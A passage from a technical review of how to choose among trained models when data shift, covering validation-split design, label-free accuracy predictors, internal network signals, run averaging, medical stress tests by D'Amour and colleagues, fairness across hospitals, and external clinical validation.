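where Q is the sum of squared distances of all examples from their overall mean, and Q_T and Q_V are the same sums within each part. Q is fixed, and so are the sizes. The split with the largest MMD is therefore the one with the least scatter within its parts, which is what k-means clustering with two clusters looks for. Napoli and White add the constraint that both parts have the same class proportions, since otherwise the algorithm might put all the dogs in one part and all the cats in the other. Their algorithm stops at a local optimum, which may not be the best split.

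The method needs no record of which hospital or camera produced an example. Napoli and White consider this an advantage even when such records exist, because a hospital's name may be a poor indicator of the differences in patients or sample preparation that cause the errors.

On Colored MNIST, the method could work where importance weighting fails. Suppose a team sets aside 15% of each class from the pooled training domains, and the clustering separates images by colour. The validation set could then be entirely green, with half its images from each class. The colour model would score 50% on it and the shape model 75%. But if the clustering separated thick pen strokes from thin ones, the colour model would still score higher. The method depends on whether the largest difference in the old data resembles the coming shift.

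Napoli and White report that their splits consistently led to better choices than other ways of splitting, across a range of datasets and training methods. They also report that test accuracy tended to be higher when the two parts of the split differed more. Their procedure scores finished models, so it can compare seeds. However, it keeps the most unusual examples out of training, and training on them might have made every candidate more robust.

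A team that has images from only one domain can create a shifted validation set artificially. *Crafting Distribution Shifts for Validation and Training in Single Source Domain Generalization* does this by applying many kinds of alteration to the source images. Compared with standard validation, this raised accuracy by a relative 15.4% when choosing between training methods, but by only 1.6% when choosing between learning rates, since a better selection rule helps little when the candidates behave alike.

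### Adding a penalty for differences between domains

Other criteria keep the ordinary validation set and penalize a model whose behaviour changes from one training domain to the next:

selection score = validation loss + λ × discrepancy.

Napoli and White list several discrepancy measures used in earlier work. Lyu and others use the MMD between the features a model computes in different domains. Another proposal uses the average variation of each feature across domains, and Wald and others use calibration error.

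How the discrepancy is measured and weighted can decide which model is chosen. In both training domains of Colored MNIST, about half of the images are red, so a discrepancy based on the overall distribution of colours is zero. Within a class, however, the share of images with the expected colour falls from 90% to 80%, while the reliability of shape stays the same. If the score is accuracy minus λ times this 10-point change, the colour model gets 85 − 10λ and the shape model gets 75, so the team picks the shape model only if λ is above 1. If the colours had matched the labels in 86% and 84% of cases, λ would have to be above 5.

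Choosing λ is another selection problem without shifted labels. Setting it very high would not work, because a model that gives the same output for every image has zero discrepancy. Liu and colleagues had a similar problem on Office-Home when they selected by calibration error alone and usually got the untrained checkpoint. They avoid this by requiring a checkpoint to be within half a point of the best validation accuracy, but that requirement would also exclude the shape model.

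### Predicting accuracy from unlabelled inputs

If the team has unlabelled inputs from the target, it can look at how each candidate responds to them. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, compared ten scores of this kind on 29 shifted datasets, with 1,444 trained models. Four did relatively well overall:

- Average thresholded confidence (ATC) sets a confidence threshold on labelled source data and takes the share of target inputs above it as the predicted accuracy.
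- Neighbourhood invariance measures how often a model gives altered copies of an input the same label.
- Agreement uses the finding that models which agree more often on shifted data also tend to be more accurate there.
- COTT, a method based on optimal transport, compares the mix of labels that a model predicts on the target with the true mix in the source validation data.

The table gives the rank correlation between each score and the models' true accuracy on a selection of the datasets.

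| Shifted data | ATC | Invariance | Agreement | COTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with artificial corruptions | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| NICO++, new backgrounds | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| PACS, new styles | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| iWildCam, new cameras | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Terra Incognita, new cameras | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.42 | −0.06 |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | 0.30 | −0.51 | −0.64 | 0.67 |
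| Waterbirds, worst group | 0.22 | −0.19 | 0.47 | −0.88 |
| CelebA, worst group | 0.39 | 0.03 | 0.16 | −0.83 |

The scores work well on artificial corruptions, which earlier studies used most. They work poorly on Terra Incognita, where oracle selection improved ERM by 5.5 points in DomainBed and a good substitute would have been useful. On Camelyon17, different scores even give rankings in opposite directions.

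Yu, Li and colleagues attribute the failures on subgroups to misplaced confidence. A model that uses a male face as evidence against blond hair will be confidently wrong about blond men. The test design probably adds to the large negative values for COTT. The CelebA test set contains only blond men, so a perfect model would label every image blond, but most people in the source images are not blond. A score that is calculated as if the label mix had not changed would rate that model badly. The same would happen with any large change in class frequencies, for example if a clinic for severe cases adopted a model trained on the general population.

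Even the high correlations are little evidence of how well the scores rank tied runs. For each PACS test domain, the 30 candidate models covered two network types and three kinds of pretraining, with five seeds of each combination. A score that put the six combinations in the right order and ordered the seeds at random would have an expected rank correlation of 0.97. None of the four scores reached that on PACS, so their correlations there could come entirely from differences in architecture and pretraining.

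### Selection when models adapt to the target

Unsupervised domain adaptation uses unlabelled target inputs during training, and badly chosen settings can do considerable harm. *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation* (2023) compares label-free criteria for choosing these settings. V-measure, which scores how well two groupings of the same examples match, was the best on average. With an adaptation method called MCC, it closed 70% of the gap between a baseline accuracy of 63.5% and the 72.4% that oracle selection reached, giving an accuracy of about 69.7%.

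This is one of the better results for label-free selection, although it is for the best of the criteria compared. *Simplifying and Stabilizing Model Selection in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* warns that existing criteria are unstable across methods and datasets and sometimes pick the worst setting available. It proposes EnsV, which validates using an ensemble's predictions for the unlabelled target inputs. But if most candidates make the same mistake, the ensemble will too, and a lone good run would look like an outlier.

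*Better Practices for Domain Adaptation* finds that holding out some of the unlabelled target data for selection improves the criteria but leaves less data for adaptation.

### Signals inside the network

Some recent proposals examine how a network computes its answers. *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) extracts a circuit for each class in each domain. A circuit is the small set of connections responsible for predicting that class in that domain. The paper's score is the average similarity between circuits for the same class in different domains, minus the average similarity between circuits for different classes. Computing it requires data from several domains but none from the target.

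Across 48 models on PACS, the score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy in the held-out domain. CKA, a common measure that compares networks' activations, reached 0.58. The models ranged from simple multilayer perceptrons to a large vision transformer, which should have made many pairs easy to rank.

Banerjee and colleagues also prove that, after sampling M domains, the chance of ranking two models in the wrong order is at most σ²/(M m²), where m is the difference between the models' long-run average scores and σ is the standard deviation of that difference across domains. If m is half of σ, the bound reaches 5% at 80 domains, whereas PACS has only four. The bound applies to ranking by circuit score. To extend it to accuracy, they assume that both rankings are identical, which a correlation of 0.88 supports only approximately.

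The 2026 CVPR paper *Inside-Out* evaluated vision transformers with six starting points, from random parameters to CLIP, on all 12 ways to train on one PACS domain and test on another. In-distribution accuracy had a rank correlation with shifted accuracy of 0.82 to 0.95, with an average of 0.88. For DDBout, the paper's own measure of a network's inner workings, the correlation ranged from 0.86 to 0.94 and averaged 0.90. DDBout beat in-distribution accuracy in ten of the 12 cases, but only slightly. The correlation for sharpness, a measure of how steeply the loss rises around the trained parameters, averaged 0.07.

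In-distribution accuracy does so well here because the candidates differ so much in quality. On PACS, the models trained from random parameters averaged 48% accuracy in distribution and 20% after the shift, while those started from OpenAI's CLIP averaged 92% and 70%. Any score that detects useful pretraining will do well on such a collection.

### Forty-eight candidates and eight biological tests

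*A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal* (Nagarsekar et al., September 2026) tests whether internal signals can replace validation when validation fails. The candidates are small neural networks that predict properties of molecules, the fitness of protein variants, or the response of cells to drugs. For each test, Nagarsekar and colleagues drew 48 combinations of learning rate, weight decay, dropout, width and depth, and trained every network for 100 epochs. They repeated this 20 or 30 times with new candidates.

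They used two kinds of signal. The first is curvature, which comes from the second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the parameters. A long-standing idea holds that flat minima, where the loss rises slowly in every direction, generalize better. The second is a cheap activation score:

P = max over batches B of (1/L) Σ_l ‖A_l‖² / (|B| w_l),

where L is the number of hidden layers, A_l holds the activations of layer l on the batch, |B| is the number of examples in it and w_l is the layer's width. A bound that links activations to curvature motivated this score. For both signals, the rule is to keep the network with the lowest value.

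On the five molecular tests, rank transfer was between 0.44 and 0.77. It was 0.72 even on the test built to make validation fail, which has familiar molecular structures in the validation set and new ones in the test set. Rank transfer was 0.19 for new drugs and nearly zero on the two protein tests. The table shows the median squared error of the chosen network, on each task's own scale, after networks that had mostly stopped working were removed.

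| Test | Rank transfer | Best candidate | Validation | Activation score | Curvature | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipophilicity, new structures | 0.72 | 0.477 | 0.495 | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.535 |
| Response to new drugs | 0.19 | 0.667 | 0.709 | 0.726 | 0.705 | 0.730 |
| Amylase variants | 0.01 | 1.47 | 2.58 | 2.12 | 2.38 | 2.51 |
| Hydrophobic Core variants | −0.10 | 20.6 | 22.9 | 22.8 | 25.3 | 23.0 |

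By these medians, choosing by validation achieved 69% of the possible gain over a random choice on the lipophilicity test and 5% on Hydrophobic Core. The internal signals did not become more useful as validation got worse, although Nagarsekar and colleagues had expected them to. On Hydrophobic Core, adding the activation score to validation made the choice significantly worse, and choosing by curvature was worse than choosing at random.

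The Hydrophobic Core test requires extrapolation, since every test variant is fitter than the fittest training variant. The networks that did best on it typically had twice the learning rate and four times the width of those selected by validation. Contrary to the usual expectation, among networks of the same size, those in sharper minima had lower test error (rank correlation −0.76).

After correction for learning rate and architecture, the activation score correlated positively with the generalization gap, the difference between test and training loss, on six of the eight tests. But a smaller gap doesn't guarantee a lower test loss, because test loss is training loss plus the gap. Suppose one network has a training loss of 0.2 and a gap of 0.5, and another has a training loss of 0.5 and a gap of 0.3. Their test losses are 0.7 and 0.8, so choosing the network with the smaller gap would give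 the higher test loss, even if the gap were measured perfectly.

The failure on amylase is worse. In the original pools, choosing by the activation score beat validation in all 20 repetitions, the only significant win for the score by itself. But in the typical network it selected, 99.8% of the hidden units were dead, meaning they never became active. The network gave nearly the same answer for every protein, so it was useless for finding the better variants. An inactive network has a very low activation score, and on this test, always predicting the training average happened to give a low squared error (1.145, against 2.54 for validation's choice). Once Nagarsekar and colleagues excluded networks with more than half their units dead, the advantage was no longer significant. They devised this exclusion after seeing the result, so they report both analyses.

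They also tried to make validation fail by moving the examples that were difficult for all the networks into the test set. In the drug-response task, rank transfer instead rose from 0.19 to 0.83 in one repetition and 0.71 in another. The harder test lowered every network's performance by a similar amount and left their order largely unchanged.

The networks in this study are small, and the candidates differ in settings as well as in seed. Large pretrained models could behave differently. The curvature results still agree with the weak correlations that *Inside-Out* reports for sharpness in much larger networks on image data.

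### Averaging instead of choosing

If no score can identify the best run, a team can combine its runs. For squared error, the benefit follows from an identity. Let K models give predictions p_k for an example with true value y, and let p̄ be their average. Then

(p̄ − y)² = average of (p_k − y)² − average of (p_k − p̄)².

The average prediction is never worse than the average model, and its advantage grows as the models disagree more. This holds on any data, shifted or not, and averaging needs no labels. Averaging protects against picking a bad run, but it can still do worse than the best run.

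Classification accuracy lacks even this guarantee. The 100 BERT runs that McCoy and colleagues tested averaged 19% on sentences with subject and object swapped, and the best run reached 66%. A majority vote is right only where at least half of the runs are right. Since the runs average 19%, that can happen on at most 38% of the examples, so a majority vote could not come near the best run. D'Amour and colleagues also found that their best single run beat the ensemble of all 50 on pixelated photographs.

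Combining predictions also means running every model on each new input. Averaging the models' parameters yields a single model, but it works only if the models are close enough. The loss rises partway along the straight line between two BERT runs in separate basins, and the average of the two runs is the midpoint of that line. Checkpoints from a single run are more likely to share a basin, and SWAD and Ensemble of Averages both average parameters within a run.

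Averaging did well in the comparisons of domain generalization methods. SWAD still ranked first when Yu, Zhang and colleagues changed the pretraining. On VLCS, Ensemble of Averages gained almost nothing from using test results to pick the seed and epoch, apparently because averaging had already removed most of the variation across seeds and epochs.

The team must still decide which network, pretraining and hyperparameters to use, and which runs to include in the average. Averaging also keeps every fault the runs share. All 100 BERT runs failed on passive sentences, and averaging them would not have revealed this.

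## Medical models that tie on the standard test

Researchers designed the corrupted photographs and the HANS sentences to make models fail. In medicine, data shifts during ordinary use, such as when a clinic buys a different camera or a hospital orders its blood tests at different hours. D'Amour and colleagues applied their protocol of retraining and stress testing to three medical models and ran a similar experiment on genetic risk scores.

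| Prediction | Models | What differed between them | Stress test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye disease from retinal photographs | 10 | Seed | A camera type absent from training |
| Skin conditions from photographs | 10 | Seed | Accuracy by skin type |
| Kidney injury from hospital records | 15 | Seed and type of network | Altered timing and number of blood tests |
| Eye pressure from genes | 1,000 | Choice of genetic variants | People outside the British majority |

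### Retinal photographs from a new camera

The retinal model detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye caused by diabetes. Such models could help most where eye doctors are scarce, and clinics there use many kinds of camera. D'Amour and colleagues took a network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it ten times on photographs from the United States and India, changing only the random initial values at the fine-tuning stage.

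Each model's score was its AUC, the probability that it gives a higher risk to a random patient with the disease than to a random patient without it. The models' AUCs varied more on 287 images from the new camera type than on the 3,712 images of the standard test. The difference in standard deviation had a one-sided p-value of 0.007.

This p-value may overstate the evidence. A score from 287 images has about 3.6 times the sampling error of a score from 3,712, and this error spreads the models' scores apart even if the models are equally good. The test allowed for uncertainty in each standard deviation, but apparently not for the extra spread caused by the smaller sample. The scores also varied more on the 287 images than on most of the camera types used in training, which is more convincing if those groups of images were similarly small.

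To compare calibration, D'Amour and colleagues plotted predicted risk against the actual frequency of disease for two of the ten models. The two models' curves were nearly identical for each of the four camera types seen in training but clearly different for the fifth. They may have picked this pair for its contrast, so the comparison doesn't show how much two runs usually differ.

A developer who chose by standard AUC would have had no warning of this. If a clinic sent every patient with a predicted risk above 30% to a specialist, it would refer about the same patients with either model when using the old cameras, but could refer quite different numbers when using the new camera. A few hundred labelled images from the new camera might be too few to rank ten models by AUC, but they could be enough to show that one model's predicted risks are badly wrong.

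### Skin conditions by skin type

The skin model predicts a skin condition from a clinical photograph. D'Amour and colleagues again fine-tuned it ten times. For the stress test, they divided the standard test set by the Fitzpatrick scale, which classifies skin from type I (lightest) to type VI (darkest), and measured accuracy within each type.

Accuracy varied more across models on some skin types than it did overall. Accuracy on smaller groups varies more by chance, so D'Amour and colleagues shuffled the skin-type labels among the images many times and checked how often accuracy on a random group of the same size varied as much.

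| Skin type | Images | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| II | 437 | 0.29 |
| III | 2,619 | 0.54 |
| IV | 798 | 0.03 |
| V | 109 | 0.42 |

Only type IV shows a difference that looks like more than sampling noise, and the evidence for it is weak. If there were no real differences, four independent tests would still produce at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower about 11% of the time. D'Amour and colleagues had expected no difference for types III and V, but leaving out those two tests only lowers the figure to 6%. They call the results exploratory.

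The result for type V is not reassuring either. D'Amour and colleagues note that, with 109 images, the test could have detected only large differences between the models.

If the differences on skin type IV are real, they barely affect overall accuracy. Type IV makes up about a fifth of the test images, so a model that is 2 points worse on it loses only 0.4 points overall, and small gains on other skin types could cancel that loss. The developer already has the images needed to check, but still needs a skin-type label for each image and, for the darker types, more patients.

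### Kidney injury and the hospital's routine

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function, common among hospital patients. The model estimates every six hours how likely a patient is to develop it within the next 48 hours. D'Amour and colleagues used the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs and trained 15 versions of the model, with five seeds for each of three types of recurrent network (SRU, UGRNN and LSTM), which read a patient's record step by step.

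Doctors diagnose kidney injury from the level of creatinine in the blood. Most patients have it measured early in the day as part of a routine panel, and a test at another hour often means that a doctor is already worried. Kidney injury was about equally common at all hours among patients in general, but it was present in 6.2% of the cases where staff took a creatinine sample between midnight and 6 a.m. and in 9.2% of those where they took one between 6 p.m. and midnight. A model can therefore learn from the hospital's testing schedule as well as from the patient's condition, and schedules differ between hospitals.

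To test for this, D'Amour and colleagues first shifted the patients' records to another time of day, then also removed the blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. A model that relied only on physiology should give about the same predictions after either change. They scored the models by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is high when a model finds most cases with few false alarms, and normalized it for how rare the injury is. The table shows their results, averaged over five seeds and the four periods of the day.

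| Network | Original records | Time shifted | Time shifted and tests removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRU | 35.6 | 34.9 | 33.7 |
| UGRNN | 35.6 | 35.2 | 34.3 |
| LSTM | 36.4 | 36.0 | 35.0 |

SRU and UGRNN tie on the original records. After both changes, UGRNN leads by 0.6 points, and each of its five models beats all five SRU models. Such complete separation would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so the two types of network very probably rely on the schedule to different degrees.

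D'Amour and colleagues describe the 15 models as tightly grouped on the standard test, where they score between 34.59 and 36.61, and more widely spread on the altered records. But the overall range shrinks from 2.0 points before the changes to 1.7 after both. The range does grow within each period of the day, from 1.1–1.2 points to 1.6–2.0.

Choosing by the standard score would have worked well here. All five LSTM models beat the other ten on the original records, and the LSTM model that scored highest there also scored highest after both changes. Across all 15 models, the rank transfer was about 0.7. Choosing by the standard score would have led to a worse model only if the developer had already ruled out LSTM. The best remaining model on the original records was an SRU, which scored 0.8 points below the best UGRNN after the changes.

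The choice of seed could still affect individual patients. D'Amour and colleagues compared two LSTM models that differed only in their seed. They moved early-morning measurements to the afternoon, removed the extra tests, and counted the decisions that crossed each model's alarm threshold as a result. One model raised 394 new alarms and dropped 1,400, while the other raised 764 and dropped 1,206. The models shared only 103 of the new alarms and 423 of the dropped ones. These counts are small compared with the roughly 333,000 early-morning creatinine measurements, but each dropped alarm could mean that a doctor learns of a failing kidney too late.

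These results support only limited conclusions about real hospitals. Kidney function varies over the day, so it is reasonable for a model's predictions to depend somewhat on the time of day. The altered records may also contain combinations that no hospital would produce.

An obvious remedy is to remove the time of day from the training data. An LSTM trained this way scored 36.8 on the standard test, slightly above the other 15 models. But D'Amour and colleagues could still recover the time of day from its internal features with 85% accuracy, because it can be inferred from the rest of the record. A developer would have to repeat the stress test to find out whether the remedy had worked.

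### A thousand genetic risk scores

A polygenic risk score predicts a trait by adding up the estimated effects of many genetic variants. D'Amour and colleagues studied pressure inside the eye, which matters for glaucoma. In UK Biobank, a large British collection of health and genetic data, they found 4,054 variants associated with eye pressure. Many of these are nearly interchangeable because people tend to inherit them together, so the usual practice is to group them into clusters, 129 in this case, and keep one variant from each.

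The choice within a cluster hardly matters for people like those in the training data. D'Amour and colleagues therefore made the choice at random 999 times and once by the standard method of PLINK, a common genetics program. They fitted a linear model to each of the 1,000 resulting sets, using data from 82,309 people whom they classed as British by genetic similarity. They tested all the models on 9,662 other people in that group and 14,898 people outside it.

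The models scored about equally well on the British test data, but their scores varied much more on the non-British data. A smaller sample cannot explain the wider spread, since the non-British test set was larger. The rank correlation between the models' scores on the two test sets was 0.135 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.20).

According to the selection formula, picking the model with the best British score would capture about 14% of the possible gain for the non-British group. For example, PLINK's choice did slightly better than most random choices on the British test data but no better than the rest on the non-British data. A developer would have had good reason to prefer it, but this would not have helped the non-British group, for whom such scores already work worst.

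This experiment provides the best evidence of the four. It covers 1,000 models and thousands of people, and the models are simple enough that unstable training cannot be the cause. The interval is too narrow, though, because it reflects the number of models but not the chance that a different sample of people would have produced different scores. The non-British group also mixes many ancestries, so a single average would not show whether a score works well for one ancestry but fails for another.

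### Fairness at other hospitals

Fairness, as well as accuracy, can be a reason to prefer one run over another. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked how to choose a model that will treat groups of patients equally at a hospital not represented in its training data. Yang and Zhang had also worked on the *Change is Hard* benchmark.

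They trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays from Boston. There was one model for each combination of four diagnostic tasks, four demographic attributes (age, race, sex, and sex combined with race), six training methods, 12 hyperparameter settings and three seeds. They then tested the models on five other collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam.

The fairness gap is the difference in error rates between two groups, such as patients under 40 and patients over 80. Three of the tasks each involve detecting one abnormality, and the error is missing a case. In the fourth task, "no finding", the error is declaring a sick patient healthy. Ordinary ERM models had gaps of up to 30 percentage points between age groups on the Boston data.

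Models with higher overall AUC in Boston also had higher AUC elsewhere, consistent with the linear relationships that Miller and colleagues found on many datasets. But a model's fairness gap in Boston did not reliably predict its gap elsewhere. For detecting fluid around the lungs, with fairness measured by age, the two gaps had a correlation of 0.98 across models. For detecting collapsed lungs, with fairness measured by sex and race combined, the correlation was −0.50, so choosing the fairest model in Boston would have tended to pick an unfair one elsewhere. Of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, five had negative correlations and three more had positive correlations below 0.5.

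Yang and colleagues explain this by splitting the gap at the new hospital into parts:

new gap = old gap + (increase in group 1's error rate − increase in group 2's error rate).

Choosing by fairness on the old data minimizes only the first part. In one example, a model was moved from CheXpert's Stanford X-rays to X-rays from Boston. At Stanford, it wrongly classified women and men as healthy at almost the same rate. In Boston, this error rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, which opened a gap of 3.2 points.

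They next compared eight selection rules that use only data from the original hospital. To avoid choosing fair models that predict poorly, they first discarded every model whose validation AUC was more than 5% below that of the best ERM model. For each of 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and attribute, they measured how much larger the chosen model's gap was than the smallest gap among the candidates.

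The rules that carried over best were based on how little a model encoded demographic attributes, not on its fairness gap. To measure encoding, Yang and colleagues froze a model's internal features and trained a simple classifier to predict a patient's age, race or sex from them. They kept the model for which this classifier did worst. The rule requires demographic labels for the original patients, but no data from the new hospital.

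A plausible reason it works is that a model that cannot tell a patient's race from an X-ray cannot use race as a shortcut, however race and disease are related at the next hospital. On the Boston data, models that encoded a demographic attribute more strongly also had larger fairness gaps, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.82 in five combinations of task and attribute. Among the training methods, DANN, which penalizes features that reveal the group, had the smallest average gap outside the Boston data.

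The size of the rule's advantage is less certain than the published statistics suggest. Yang and colleagues report a p-value of about 10⁻⁹³ for least encoding against smallest fairness gap. A rank-sum test on two sets of 42 results cannot give a value below 10⁻²⁵, so they apparently applied it to the 1,000 bootstrap resamples of those results. Drawing more resamples would lower the p-value without adding any patients. The 42 combinations also overlap, since 16 use CheXpert and many share the same X-rays. The direction of the result is credible, but other researchers should test it with different hospitals before anyone relies on the rule.

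Choosing for equal error rates can also favor models whose calibration differs more between groups. On the "no finding" task, models with smaller fairness gaps had larger calibration gaps, with correlations from −0.45 for sex and race combined to −0.85 for age. A stated risk of 20% might then be accurate for one group and too low for another. Yang and colleagues also point out that some diseases depend on sex or age, and that a model for such a disease should use that information.

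A hospital that adopts a single large pretrained model has no set of runs to choose from. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* found that one such model for chest X-rays missed disease more often in women, Black patients and younger patients across five datasets, with larger gaps between groups than radiologists had. Race could also be predicted from the model's features more accurately than radiologists could recognize it. A rule that selects models by how little demographic information they encode could flag this model as risky, but it could not give the hospital a better one.

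### Internal and external validation in clinical studies

In clinical research, internal validation tests a model on patients from the development data, and external validation tests it on patients from elsewhere. Many studies now report both for several candidate models, so a reader can work out how much external performance would have been lost by choosing the model with the best internal score. The candidates usually differ in method as well as in seed, which makes them easier to separate than training runs with tied scores.

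The loss from choosing a model by its internal AUC was largest in *Predicting atrial fibrillation in patients with acute respiratory failure using machine learning*, which compares six models. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, had the highest internal AUC, 0.816, but its external AUC was 0.771 (95% interval 0.758 to 0.784). Random forest, which combines trees in a different way, had the highest external AUC, 0.822, so choosing XGBoost would have lowered external AUC by about 0.05. The two datasets, MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, come from the same Boston hospital, which makes the external test less independent than usual, but the ranking of the models still changed.

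*Structured Screen-and-Select for Ultra-High-Dimensional Variable Selection* (2026) reports a smaller loss for models that predict survival from gene activity and clinical data. It uses the C-index, the share of patient pairs that a model puts in the right order of survival. On the external patients, the model that had done best on internal data scored 0.645, and the best model scored 0.672. A difference of 0.027 in one group of patients could be due to chance. More worryingly, a simple model using only clinical data scored 0.668, and the internal winner's overall prediction error was about 60% higher than the simple model's (0.267 against 0.165). A team that trusted the internal ranking would have added the genes and got worse predictions.

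These losses somewhat overstate what external selection would gain, because the external winner's score is partly luck.

In other studies, the internal choice held up on external data. In *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance*, logistic regression had the best internal AUC of seven models, at 0.783, and stayed ahead of its two closest internal rivals externally, with 0.710 against 0.650 and 0.645. The ranking below it changed, as a nearest-neighbour model that had trailed both rivals internally, at 0.639, passed them externally, at 0.666. The external interval for logistic regression runs from 0.600 to 0.820, which is too wide to establish any order. The study also used the external results to settle on logistic regression, so they are no longer an independent test of it.

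*Preoperative Prediction of Lymph Node Metastasis in Colorectal Cancer* reports similar results with more precise figures. Random forest had an internal AUC of 0.803, close to the best of the seven models at 0.809, and the highest external AUC, 0.776. Two other models were not significantly worse externally. When several models are this close on both internal and external data, either kind of validation leads to an acceptable choice.

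The same is true in *Medical Image Segmentation*. In two of the cases where internal validation failed to pick the best run, the run it picked had an overlap score only 0.005 and 0.009 lower, which is within measurement noise.

External results can also differ from each other. *Benchmarking the Domain Gap* (2026) compares models that classify images from a swallowed camera capsule. Their ranking on the source dataset was a useful guide to their ranking on one external dataset but a poor guide to another, and nothing in the source data indicated which to expect. Even where the source ranking was useful, the model that came second externally had placed eighth on the source, so a team that tested only its top few models externally would have missed it.

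*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that performance depended more on the pair of training and test datasets than on the type of network, and that no type was robust everywhere. A ResNet-50 that did best on one dataset's internal test called nearly everything negative on another dataset, detecting only 0.1% of the positive cases while correctly clearing 99.9% of the negative ones. AUC, which doesn't depend on the decision threshold, fell much less than the scores that do. Part of such a failure therefore comes from a badly placed threshold, which a hospital could correct with local data without changing models.

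A model may also score low at an external hospital because the patients there are harder to predict than those elsewhere. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) uses a generative model to measure how similar individual patients are to the target population, and applies this measure to 30-day mortality prediction at five hospitals, holding out each in turn.

Zhang, Do and Lee (2026), in *Improving External Prediction in New Clusters with Mixed-Effects Models*, make this precise for linear models. Their expected squared error at a new hospital has three parts:

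error = error in the estimated effects + variation between hospitals + variation between patients.

They compare ordinary regression with a mixed model, which allows each hospital its own baseline during training. At a new hospital the baseline is unknown, so the two models differ only in the first part of the error, which can be small. In one of their simulations, with 40 training hospitals, the two kinds of variation contributed 5 units of the mixed model's total error of 5.21, so nearly all the error at a new hospital was common to both models.

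Internal validation can be misleading in such a comparison. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Bouwmeester and others of models for yes-or-no outcomes. The mixed model separated high-risk from low-risk patients better only when it could use the estimated baseline of a known hospital. At new hospitals, the two models did about equally well. A team that validated on more patients from its own hospitals would have chosen the mixed model for an advantage that it would not have at new hospitals.

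Validating on a single external hospital can also be misleading. Suppose patients stay in intensive care for 3 days at the average hospital. One model correctly predicts 3 days on average, while another predicts 3.5. If patients at the validation hospital stay for 4 days, the second model will have the smaller error there. It is the right choice for that hospital, but a team that chose it for use at other hospitals would be choosing the worse model.

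## Stress-test suites before clinical and other high-stakes use

Few researchers test their radiology models on data from a second source. A Johns Hopkins team found that only 83 of the 6,018 papers it reviewed had used an external dataset, according to Radiology AI's *Exploring Model Generalizability*. AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?* reports that of the 86 algorithms in those studies, more than 80% did worse on the external data and 24% did substantially worse. Several groups have therefore proposed that developers run a suite of stress tests on a model before clinical use.

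Developers can use a stress-test suite to decide whether a single finished model is good enough to deploy, or to choose which of several tied runs to keep. Most of the proposals address only the first decision.

### Three types of stress test

D'Amour and colleagues start from a contract, an explicit, falsifiable statement of how the model should behave. They distinguish three types of test.

A *stratified* test divides an ordinary test set by some feature and compares the model's scores on the parts. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that detects pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) on chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 on images that showed a chest drain and 0.77 on the rest. Doctors insert these drains to treat pneumothorax, so the model had partly learned to recognize the treatment. It did worst on untreated patients, who would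 benefit most from detection. The test needs no new images, but someone has to label which existing images show a drain.

A *shifted* test scores the model on data from a different distribution, such as data from another instrument. *Training-only ultrasound-specific augmentation for ovarian tumor segmentation across B-mode and contrast-enhanced ultrasound* (2026) describes a model that outlines ovarian tumours. The study used 820 ordinary ultrasound images for development, 382 for an internal test, and 170 images taken with a contrast agent for a stress test. It fixed these roles before analysing any results.

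A *contrastive* test alters individual inputs and compares the model's answers before and after. The score might be the share of inputs for which at least one altered version changes the model's decision. Average accuracy can hide such changes. If an alteration makes a model miss ten cases it had found and find ten it had missed, 20 decisions change but its accuracy stays the same.

The 2024 paper *RadEdit* uses an image generator to make such alterations. In one test, it removes the pneumothorax from an X-ray and keeps the drain. A model that still predicts a pneumothorax is probably relying on the drain, unless the edit left traces of the disease. The stratified test isolates the drain's effect less well, because patients with drains may also have larger pneumothoraces that are easier to see.

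### What D'Amour and colleagues recommend

D'Amour and colleagues argue that their experiments underestimate the problem because they mostly changed only the seed. Developers also choose initialization schemes, optimizers and batch sizes by convention, and each choice can affect what the model learns. The team would like researchers to map all the models that a procedure could return with equal in-distribution scores.

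D'Amour and colleagues also recommend building stress tests for each application. Scores on different stress tests are only weakly correlated, so a general robustness benchmark cannot replace a list of specific requirements. A medical model may need to work across years, patient groups and hospital routines, and which of these matter depends on where doctors will use it. They therefore think that shared practices for building tests may be more useful than one standard suite. They add that a stress-test result describes a single checkpoint, not an architecture or a training method, so a developer who retrains a model that passed has to test it again.

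Once a team has written down its requirements, it can use them to choose among runs or to constrain training. D'Amour and colleagues contrast this with averaging all the runs, including the bad ones. A team can also combine the two approaches by averaging only the runs that meet the requirements. D'Amour and colleagues expect that such constraints need not lower in-distribution accuracy when underspecification is the main problem. This is plausible for tied runs but does not apply to conflicts like the one in Colored MNIST.

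Their simplest example of adding outside knowledge comes from epidemiology. Let β be the rate at which an infected person transmits a disease, and D the number of days that the person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, when nearly everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people I follows

dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D) × I.

Early case counts therefore reveal only the difference β − 1/D. This difference is 0.2 per day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.7 and D = 2, so the two models fit the early data equally well. But in the first model, each case initially causes βD = 3 others and about 30% of the population is infected at the peak, while in the second, each case initially causes 1.4 others and the peak is below 5%.

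D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model by gradient descent and found that the starting value of D determined the forecast. Epidemiologists who advise governments avoid this by estimating D from separate data on the course of the infection and by testing their models in forecasting scenarios.

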